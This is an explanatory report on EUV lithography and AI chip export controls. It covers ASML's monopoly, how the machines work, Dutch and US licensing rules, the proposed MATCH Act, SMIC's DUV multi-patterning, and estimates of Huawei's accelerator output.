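# EUV lithography as a chokepoint in AI chip export controls

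## What EUV lithography does and why only one company supplies it

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on computer chips, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). Makers of the most advanced processors, including those that train and run AI systems, rely on it. Only one company, ASML of Veldhoven in the Netherlands, sells the machines, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. EUV has therefore become a central part of the export controls with which the United States and its allies try to limit China's AI hardware, and it appears often in proposals for governing AI.

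*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) explains that lithography works much like developing a photograph. A mask carries the circuit pattern, and the machine projects a shrunken image of it onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. Developer then washes away part of the photoresist, leaving a stencil through which other machines etch the wafer or add material to it. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, adding layers until the wafer holds finished chips.

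Finer lines make smaller transistors, so more fit on a chip of a given size and the chip can do more calculations at once. Smaller transistors also need less charge to switch, so each calculation uses less energy, which matters a lot to data centres short of electricity. Both effects increase compute, the processing power available for training and running AI systems. The industry sells these improvements in generations called process nodes, with names such as "7 nm" or "5 nm" that no longer measure any feature on the chip. In a July interview about its results, ASML (2026) described huge demand from AI for the 5, 4 and 3 nm nodes.

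*Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) describes technological chokepoints as single points in a supply chain through which entire industries must pass. Export controls need a stricter definition, because refusing to sell achieves little if buyers can find a way around that point or a rival can copy it within two years. In this stricter sense, a chokepoint is a step with very few suppliers, no good substitute and slow entry for newcomers, so that refusing supply there constrains everything downstream. EUV clearly has very few suppliers. Whether it has a substitute depends largely on optics, and the history of the machine is the best guide to how slow entry is.

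### How the machine works

Almost every material, including air and glass, absorbs light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. An EUV machine therefore has no lenses, and its light travels through a vacuum the whole way. The light is also hard to produce because no lamp emits enough of it.

The process starts with a nozzle that fires droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber at about 50,000 a second. A high-powered laser hits each droplet twice, first with a weak pulse that flattens it and then with a much stronger one that turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma emits light with a wavelength of around 13.5 nm. A curved mirror gathers this light and passes it to further mirrors, which shape the beam and direct it at the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern laid over it in absorbing material.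 A last set of mirrors shrinks the reflected image and focuses it on the wafer, while the mask and wafer move in step so that the pattern sweeps across one patch of silicon after another.

The mirrors absorb most of the light. Each one is a stack of thin alternating films of molybdenum and silicon, and even a good one reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left (0.7 to the tenth power is 0.028). The source therefore has to be extremely bright, because a chipmaker needs each machine to expose hundreds of wafers an hour, for years, with few stoppages. With a dim source, the machine would be too slow to make money, however fine the lines it printed. ASML's main current model, the NXE:3800E, handles 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025.

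### How fine a line each machine can print

The usual yardstick is the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in the densest pattern of parallel lines that a single exposure can print:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather and focus. It equals the refractive index of the medium between the optics and the wafer multiplied by the sine of the cone's half-angle. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the process, including how the light strikes the mask, how engineers adjust the mask's shapes to offset blurring, and how the resist behaves. For a single exposure, k1 cannot fall below 0.25, and 0.3 is demanding but workable in production.

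The previous generation of machines, immersion DUV, uses glass lenses and deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. Immersion machines reach 1.35 by placing a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, because water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength. Ordinary EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33. A newer type, High-NA EUV, reaches 0.55 with larger mirrors that widen the half-angle of the cone of light from about 19 degrees to about 33.

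| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.3 | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm |

Immersion DUV prints the coarsest lines of the three, despite having the widest aperture, because its wavelength is fourteen times longer than EUV's. Shrinking the lines from 43 nm to 12 nm lets one exposure print roughly twelve times as many features in the same area.

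Real chips differ by much less than that factor. A chipmaker without EUV can build one fine layer from several coarser exposures or processing steps, a technique called multi-patterning. This takes more time and more masks, and it creates more chances for defects. VerWey cites ASML's estimate that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. ASML has an obvious interest in that comparison, though it sells both kinds of machine. DUV can therefore replace EUV at 7 nm, but it is a poor substitute, and its disadvantage grows as the lines get finer. Chipmakers that own EUV machines use them only for the finest layers and print the rest with DUV, so ASML expects sales of the two to rise together.

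### How ASML came to be alone

The idea of EUV lithography dates from the 1980s and came from outside the Netherlands. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began considering it in 1984 and presented his first results in 1986 to an audience that, in VerWey's account, hardly believed them. The same year, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories took a similar proposal to the US government. The reviewers were scathing because they thought nobody would ever need features of 0.1 micrometres (100 nm) on a silicon chip.

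Even so, the American government funded much of the early work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed a complete system in 1988, and by the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories and Bell Labs had demonstrated one with a laser-plasma source. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started an advanced lithography programme in 1991 and put about $1 billion into it over 14 years, not all of it for EUV. After the Department of Energy cut its EUV funding in the mid-1990s, the chipmaker Intel led a consortium, EUV LLC, which from 1997 committed $250 million to the national laboratories in return for rights to the resulting inventions.

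The consortium still needed a company that could turn the research into a product. Nikon and Canon of Japan led the lithography market, but the US government feared Japanese dominance in chips and would not let EUV LLC license its technology to them. ASML seemed neutral, and it joined in 1999, over objections from some US officials, after promising to build an American factory and to buy 55% of the components for its future EUV machines from US suppliers. Two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group's lithography business, the last American maker of lithography machines.

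In 2001 ASML also assigned a small team to build a prototype. The first prototypes shipped in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State. A pre-production machine went to Samsung in 2010, by which time the price had reached $120 million, up from the $15 million to $20 million suppliers had been quoting in 2001. ASML was short of cash, and in 2012 its three most important customers paid for shares in the company and for further EUV research. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC committed $1 billion each. The last big obstacle was the light source. Later that year ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, the San Diego firm developing the light source, and it solved the problem with help from the German laser maker Trumpf. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

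The American refusal to license Japanese firms only partly explains why Nikon and Canon do not supply EUV machines. The former head of EUV LLC later blamed that refusal for preventing a competitive market from forming, but both companies had also backed rival methods. Canon had invested heavily in one that used X-rays, and Nikon in one that used electron beams, which it gave up only in 2005, when it was plainly too slow for mass production. The crash of 2001 had meanwhile squeezed research budgets across the industry, and engineers kept finding ways to improve DUV, which made EUV look less urgent and delayed any income from it. Canon dropped out in 2009. Nikon got much closer. Intel bought $90 million of its bonds in 2003, partly to keep it working on EUV, and in 2007 Nikon reported that its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and a Japanese joint venture. It quit in 2011 as costs climbed.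 Nikon had developed a machine despite being shut out of the American consortium, but it seems to have lacked a way to pay for the last and most expensive stage of development, which ASML's customers funded for ASML a year later.

EUV lithography took 18 years to go from ASML's prototype project to commercial chips, with help from American laboratories and the world's richest chipmakers. That is a slow path to market, but a newcomer today might need less time because it would know that the method works and which approaches failed.

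A newcomer would also have to replace ASML's suppliers. ASML reportedly makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself, and it counted 5,100 suppliers across its whole business in 2025. Some parts have only one supplier. The German firm Zeiss supplies all the optics, and its mirrors are among the most flawless objects ever manufactured. Trumpf provides the laser, and ASML's Cymer division still develops and builds the light source in San Diego. Casteels counts Cymer's work there among the reasons Washington has so much say over a Dutch product. Even with a copy of the machine, a chipmaker would still need photoresist, blank masks and instruments that check masks for defects, which come from other specialists, many of them Japanese.

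### Prices, output and buyers

An ordinary EUV machine costs €170 million to €200 million and a High-NA machine about €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, a report on ASML's 2025 results. The range for ordinary machines looks a little out of date. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives ASML's 2025 revenue from EUV machines as €11.6 billion, and ASML's *Financial performance* attributes that revenue to 48 machines, an average of about €240 million each. Without four High-NA machines at €350 million each, the average for the other 44 is about €230 million.

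ASML makes few EUV machines, though output is growing fast. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 ordinary EUV machines and around 130 immersion DUV machines. It plans to increase both by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring EUV capacity to about 85 machines and then about 110. By July it had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company's admission in October that even the planned increases would not fully meet demand. Because demand exceeds supply, ASML probably loses little EUV revenue at present by not selling to China.

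ASML has few customers, and TSMC is the largest. Less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe. South Korea, where the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix are based, was the largest customer country in the first quarter of 2026, when EUV brought in two-thirds of machine revenue, according to heise online. Memory makers are using EUV to print more layers of their chips, and AI systems need a lot of memory. China still buys a lot of older equipment. Tom's Hardware reported that it took 33% of ASML's machines in 2025, none of them EUV.

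### High-NA machines and AI chips

High-NA EUV has only just entered production. Huang (2026) reports in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that ten machines were running at four customers in September 2026, and three more were on their way or being installed. Huang argues that cost will now decide how quickly chipmakers adopt them.

The first high-volume product made with High-NA is an Intel PC processor. ASML announced in July that Intel uses High-NA for certain layers of some Panther Lake chips (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). Intel has also qualified those layers on ordinary EUV machines, so even this chip does not depend on High-NA. By September, Intel had run more than a million wafers through its High-NA machines, including those used for testing and research as well as production (ASML,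 2026).

Large AI chips are harder to print on the new High-NA machines. The machines' optics shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction, where ordinary EUV shrinks it fourfold. A standard 6-inch mask therefore covers half the usual area, about 429 square millimetres instead of 858. A larger chip needs two exposures that join up precisely, which engineers call stitching. ASML and TSMC want to avoid stitching by using 12-inch masks, and ASML (2026) gives 2031 as the target for a pilot line and 2033 for production.

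TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, intends to start using High-NA in volume in 2030, initially with the smaller masks, after years of playing down the technology's near-term value (van Gerven, 2026, *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*). Samsung plans to use High-NA for mass-produced DRAM, the standard type of working memory, by 2028 (ASML, 2026), so the technology may well reach AI hardware through memory first. No AI accelerator, meaning a chip module built for AI workloads such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, is yet known to be made in volume on High-NA machines. Ordinary EUV machines, with an aperture of 0.33, print the finest layers of the leading accelerators on sale today.

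## The export restrictions, from the 2019 Dutch licence to the 2026 MATCH Act

The Dutch government keeps EUV machines out of China by not granting export licences for them. It has never passed a law against selling them there. The practice goes back to an order that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reportedly placed in 2018 for one EUV machine worth about $150 million. The Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export it.

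ASML needed that licence because of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on a list of goods with both civil and military uses to control. The European Union copies the list into its own regulation, and each member state decides on licences for its own exporters. The list covers any wafer lithography machine that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV. It also covers machines that can print features of 45 nm or less, as calculated by the half-pitch formula with k1 fixed at 0.35. For immersion DUV the result is 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or 50 nm, so it fell just outside the list and ASML could sell it to China without a licence.

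In 2018, the United States started pressing the Dutch to stop the EUV sale. Officials told Reuters in January 2020 that the two governments had held at least four rounds of talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in June 2019, and in July White House officials gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence after it expired on 30 June, and the machine never shipped.

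Because the decision concerned a single licence, the Dutch government did not have to write a new rule or defend one in public. A later government could reverse the decision just as quietly, but none has done so in seven years.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American officials had first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US export rules cover some goods made abroad. Under the oldest test, the de minimis threshold, a foreign product needs a US licence if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, for most destinations, including China. An EUV machine contains a lot of American technology, above all Cymer's light source, but the Commerce Department's audit reportedly put ASML's machine below 25%, so Washington had to rely on persuasion. The department can lower the threshold, however, and at zero a product with any controlled American part would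 need a licence.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with specified American technology or software, or in factories whose main equipment was made with such technology, regardless of what parts the goods contain. In 2020 the US government used it to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei, although TSMC made them in Taiwan. In December 2024 it applied the rule to chipmaking machines, including those that merely contain a chip made with American technology, as almost any modern machine does. But it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own.

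Washington also has authority over Americans, and over American parts before they leave the country. It could refuse to let Cymer export light sources for machines that ASML intends to sell to China, without claiming authority over the finished machines. This would block EUV sales to China, because ASML has no other supplier of EUV light sources, but it would be less effective against immersion DUV, because the Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes light sources for those machines.

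### From EUV to immersion DUV

In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive goods under US jurisdiction without a licence. The department said it would by default refuse licences for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nm or below, such as EUV machines. SMIC could still buy Dutch-made immersion DUV machines.

The rules of 7 October 2022 went much further, restricting exports of AI chips to China and of American chipmaking equipment to any Chinese factory making advanced chips, which for processors meant 14 or 16 nm and below. They also barred Americans from helping such factories without a licence, and ASML told its US staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rules. ASML could still ship immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands. American toolmakers had lost customers that their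 Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep, and the US government wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar restrictions.

The three governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but never published it. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect that July. The Dutch regulation, which followed on 1 September, required a licence to export the more capable immersion DUV machines outside the EU. It named no country or company. The regulation sorts the machines by overlay, which measures how precisely a machine lays one pattern on top of another. Multi-patterning depends on precise overlay, so this is a sensible criterion. The limit of 1.5 nm covered ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and every later immersion model.

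ASML had licences to keep shipping these models until the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024 it disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked one of them, for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The revocation affected a small number of Chinese customers. Later that month ASML told investors that it did not expect to receive licences to ship the NXT:2000i or anything newer to China that year.

A US regulation issued on 17 October 2023, and in force a month later, covered more machines than the Dutch rule. It raised the overlay limit to 2.4 nm, which brought in two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It also set the de minimis threshold for these machines at zero if they were going to a factory that makes advanced chips, so ASML needed US permission to send them there even though they were Dutch. ASML could still supply Chinese factories that make older kinds of chip.

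The American rule's zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country had its own export controls on the machine. The Dutch government used this exemption from 7 September 2024, when it began requiring a licence for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington. The change affected who decided on licences more than which machines could be exported.

In both 2023 and 2024, the Dutch government adopted a control that Washington had already wanted, but kept responsibility for licensing. US pressure then eased. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Biden administration updated its chip controls every year from October 2022, and that the US government has made no substantive update since December 2024. Congress has tried to make up for the lack of updates.

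### What the MATCH Act would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. Ten members from both parties joined him as original cosponsors. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, led a companion bill in the Senate.

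The bill directs US agencies to identify chokepoints. Equipment qualifies if no "country of concern", a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. This test is close to the stricter sense of "chokepoint" that export controls need, but it covers only whether China has caught up, not how soon it might.

Whatever the agencies find, the original text lists all immersion DUV machines, regardless of overlay, and several kinds of etching and deposition tool. Under countrywide controls, the government would require a licence to send these tools anywhere in China and would refuse to grant one. Existing factories in China whose owners are based elsewhere, such as those of Samsung and SK hynix, would be exempt.

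A second set of controls has fewer targets but forbids more. It would apply to any Chinese-owned factory making advanced chips and to every facility of certain companies, including SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. Suppliers could not send these facilities anything under US jurisdiction, even a simple part, or service machines already there. The bill defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. Lithography machines need regular attention from their makers, so a ban on servicing could reduce what Chinese factories produce with machines they already own.

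The allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and the agencies could extend this once by up to 90 days. If any ally missed the deadline, the US government would have to impose the controls itself, either by claiming authority over the foreign machines or by restricting the American components in them. Under the bill, it could claim authority over any foreign product that has any amount of controlled American content or contains a chip presumably made with American technology. Once an ally had adopted the controls, the US government could lift its own from that country's exports. The law would expire after five years.

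The measure would change little for EUV in practice, since the Dutch government already refuses the licences and no Chinese factory has an EUV machine to service, so the dispute is almost entirely about DUV. The measure would still add an American legal barrier to the existing Dutch licensing practice on EUV.

Baumgartner softened the bill within weeks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), drafted on 20 April for the Foreign Affairs Committee, differs from the first version in these ways:

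| | Bill as introduced | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for new equipment | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required |
| Immersion DUV | All machines, by name | By reference to entries on the US control list |
| SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | All facilities | Facilities already under US restrictions |
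| Huawei and Hua Hong | All facilities | Not named; their advanced-chip factories still count |

The substitute may retreat less on machines than it appears to. It requires officials to ignore part of the technical limits in the control-list entry for lithography, so it probably still covers most or all immersion DUV machines. The wording on servicing is also unclear. The main provisions require only a licence, but a later reporting clause requires officials to review servicing applications under "the same standard", directly after a clause that sets a presumption of refusal for exports.

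### Where the bill stands

The sponsors' best chance is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June Baumgartner offered a version of the MATCH Act with the 240-day deadline as an amendment to the House's draft of the NDAA (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its bill in July while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). The MATCH Act made more headway in the Senate, where senior senators had put it into a package of amendments with two bills on AI chips, according to a July news item republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

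*Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that the White House and the technology industry still opposed all three bills in August. In November, a scandal broke over Nvidia chips smuggled to China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson on a growing consensus for limits on chip exports. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) judges that the MATCH Act had looked unlikely to pass until the scandal.

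On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval they needed. The negotiated version apparently combines the original 150 days with the softer treatment of servicing, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so. As of 5 December Congress had not held its final vote, which it hoped to hold before the holiday recess. The MATCH Act is very likely to become law if it stays in the package, but a similar measure on AI chips was dropped from last year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

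### The case for forcing the allies' hand

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group which supports the MATCH Act, argues that American toolmakers face tougher restrictions than Dutch and Japanese ones, which costs them sales without depriving China of the tools. It also argues that China uses front companies to get around controls on named buyers. A countrywide control would address this because officials would no longer have to work out which Chinese factory a machine was really for.

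The fairness argument holds for etching and deposition, where American firms compete with Tokyo Electron of Japan. It has little to do with lithography, where ASML has no American rival left, so the case for restricting its machines has to rest on security.

The sponsors' worry about stockpiling has some support. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49% in the first quarter of 2024. That period began just after the three governments reached their understanding, and for part of it ASML could still ship the newly restricted models. ASML attributed much of the jump to a backlog of old orders, so not all of it was a rush to beat the controls. But buyers who expect a restriction have good reason to order early, and the bill's drafters acknowledge in its waiver clause that extra time for diplomacy also lets China stock up. The bill's limits on servicing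 and spare parts matter partly because they also affect machines that China has already bought.

### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making the decision. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that the government calls the bill unacceptable extraterritorial overreach, and that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to settle export controls by consultation. Members of the Dutch parliament have backed the government, and some want protective measures at European level, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (快科技, 2026). *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and told reporters in November that he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

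The controls also threaten ASML's revenue, about 20% of which will come from China this year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, while JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimates that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. JPMorgan's lower figure would make sense if ASML kept selling China its simpler machines or found other buyers for some of the restricted ones. ASML maintains that cutting China off would speed up Chinese toolmaking.

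Reiners also warns of Chinese retaliation. When Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies suffered too, and Reiners expects China would readily make an example of the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing its machines. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025, Beijing retaliated by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant, and carmakers across Europe ran short of parts.

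This makes the bill's offer to allies less attractive than it seems. If the Dutch government adopted the controls, it would regain its licensing authority, as it did in 2024, but China would blame it for the restrictions. If it refused, it could tell Beijing that the decision was American. ASML would lose the business in both cases.

Europe also wants different things from the policy. Reiners argues that European governments have grown much tougher on China, but that they are mostly defending their own industries against Chinese overcapacity and have no particular wish to hold back Chinese AI. Reiners counts Chinese competition with the closed American AI companies as a benefit to the EU. Better consultation would not remove this disagreement about aims. It applies less to EUV, where the Dutch government has kept up its refusal since 2019, than to the older machines and their maintenance.

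How much pressure the law put on the Dutch would depend heavily on the president. Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over enforcement, and Trump has tried to stay on good terms with Xi Jinping. The text allows such discretion because officials may accept allied controls that have "the same practical effect" as American ones, and they judge which controls qualify. A more hawkish administration could interpret that phrase much more strictly.

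## How China makes chips without EUV and is trying to build its own machine

China makes its most advanced chips with ASML's immersion DUV machines. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022 and has refined that process twice since. It uses the latest version, called N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, the main processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones.

### How multi-patterning works

The finest metal wires in the Kirin 9030 repeat every 32.5 nm. This distance, called the pitch, is twice the half-pitch in the resolution formula. The finest pitch a single immersion exposure can print is roughly 80 nm, so SMIC has to fit more than two wires into the space where one exposure can print only one.

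The extra lines come from thin films. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary ridges, and another tool coats them with an even film. An etching tool then strips the film from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of the ridges. After the factory removes the ridges, two strips of film stand where each ridge stood, so the pitch is halved. An 80 nm pitch becomes 40 nm, which is still too coarse. Repeating the cycle with the strips as the new ridges reduces the pitch to a quarter of the original. SMIC can then start with ridges 130 nm apart, which an immersion machine prints easily.

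The method spaces the lines evenly because the spacing depends on the film's thickness. But it produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires. Those cuts have to land within a few nanometres of the right place.

### What the teardowns found

Two firms have taken the Kirin 9030 apart. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process that December as N+3 and described it as an extension of SMIC's 7 nm technology, "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SemiAnalysis published many more measurements the following June, in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Its laboratory examined a cross-section of the chip under an electron microscope and compared the layers with those of a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6, a late version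 of 7 nm that uses some EUV.

The pattern of the 32.5 nm wires is consistent with quartering, and the patterns of the next two metal layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with halving. The TSMC chip needed only halving. SMIC's transistors are about 5% denser than TSMC's, partly because SMIC also saved space in the layout, for example by placing electrical contacts directly over the working part of each transistor.

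| Process | Uses EUV | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | Yes | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | No | 113 |
| TSMC N5 | Yes | about 138 |
| TSMC N3P | Yes | about 224 |

By this measure N+3 belongs with the 7 nm processes, though it is often described as 5 nm. The chip also uses a lot of power. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer arithmetic on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, though some of that gap comes from Huawei's design and would remain on a better process.

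A teardown cannot measure yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because chips on sale have already passed testing. It also cannot show what a wafer costs or how many wafers SMIC makes. The STEEL team infers from the extra patterning that N+3 costs more than N6 and is less mature. This is very likely right, but the cross-sections do not show how large either difference is.

The same team estimates that a future SMIC N+4 process could match the density of TSMC's N5 if SMIC shortened its circuit cells and used pitch quartering on more layers. Each change is plausible alone, but combining them would be harder than the step to N+3. SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction, so controls aimed at SMIC alone will have less effect.

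### How many AI chips the DUV machines could make

*The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 paper by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that SMIC's 5 nm-class process, N+3, costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. Both figures are weak evidence because they come from a March 2025 item on a hardware news site, published months before anyone could buy a phone with an N+3 chip. If they are right, the 40–50% is the extra cost of a wafer, and 60–80% of TSMC's chips work, then each working SMIC chip would cost four to six times as much as one from TSMC.

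Low yield hurts AI accelerators more than phones because they use larger pieces of silicon, called dies. Defects fall roughly at random, so the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area. The Kirin 9030 phone chip covers about 140 mm². Huawei's current accelerator, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and the earlier Ascend 910C had two of about 665 mm². If 20% of the 400 mm² dies worked, the same density of defects would leave about 57% of the phone chips working, but only 7% of the 665 mm² dies. In a September 2026 report on Huawei's plans, the research group Epoch AI suggests that Huawei shrank its dies for this reason as it came to depend on SMIC.

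Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate how much the machines could produce. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for about 70% of its immersion sales, so they probably acquired close to 90. A machine that exposed 275 wafers an hour all year would make 2.4 million passes. They conclude that these machines could support several million 7 nm-class wafers.

That looks like an upper limit, but a more cautious calculation still suggests that a single year's purchases could produce about 30 million good dies annually. Ninety machines at that speed make 216 million passes a year. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and repeating the dozen or so finest ones brings the total to perhaps 100 per wafer, so the machines could process about 2.2 million wafers. If maintenance and idle time halve that, 1.1 million wafers remain. Each holds around 140 dies of the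 Ascend 950's size, and the calculation assumes that only 20% of them work.

Huawei needs about a tenth as many. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, which would take 3 million dies at two per accelerator. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported an older internal target of up to 1.6 million dies, including those already in stock.

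### What else limits Huawei's output

Many of the 90 machines do other work. Most were from the NXT:1980 series. By 2024, ASML could sell these without American permission only to factories making older kinds of chip. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. That is about two-thirds of what the 90 machines could support on the cautious calculation. China has several hundred DUV machines.

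AI accelerators have to share SMIC's advanced lines with phone chips. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). If those chips were all about the size of the Kirin 9030, they would take roughly 130,000 wafers a year, more than the roughly 105,000 that Huawei's accelerators need at a 20% yield. The AI chip designer Cambricon also wants wafers from these lines for the 500,000 accelerators it hopes to make in 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*).

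Huawei's phones and accelerators together would fill only about a third of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. Either other customers use much of the rest or the estimates of capacity and yield are too high, and nobody outside SMIC seems to know which.

Memory is probably the tightest limit. Most leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and Chinese firms have only begun to make it in quantity. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators, half use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 depend on newly smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Packaging, which joins the dies and memory into one module, is another constraint, and a failure at that stage wastes all the good parts inside.

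Huawei's past output is a poor measure of how many chips SMIC can make, because Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, mostly using those dies, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by mid-2026, so this year is the first real test of Chinese production.

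So far output has kept growing. Huawei had 28% of China's AI accelerator market in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia had 34%, according to the market research firm IDC (TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026)). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's blog post relaying the same IDC data, puts Huawei's shipments at 572,000. Huawei would have to ship over 900,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

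The gap with Nvidia in computing power is much wider than the Chinese market shares suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. It estimates Nvidia's output at 23 million on the same measure, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The American Enterprise Institute gives China 1–2% of the capacity of the "US-led chip ecosystem", but it takes that figure from a magazine article and does not explain what the figure measures.

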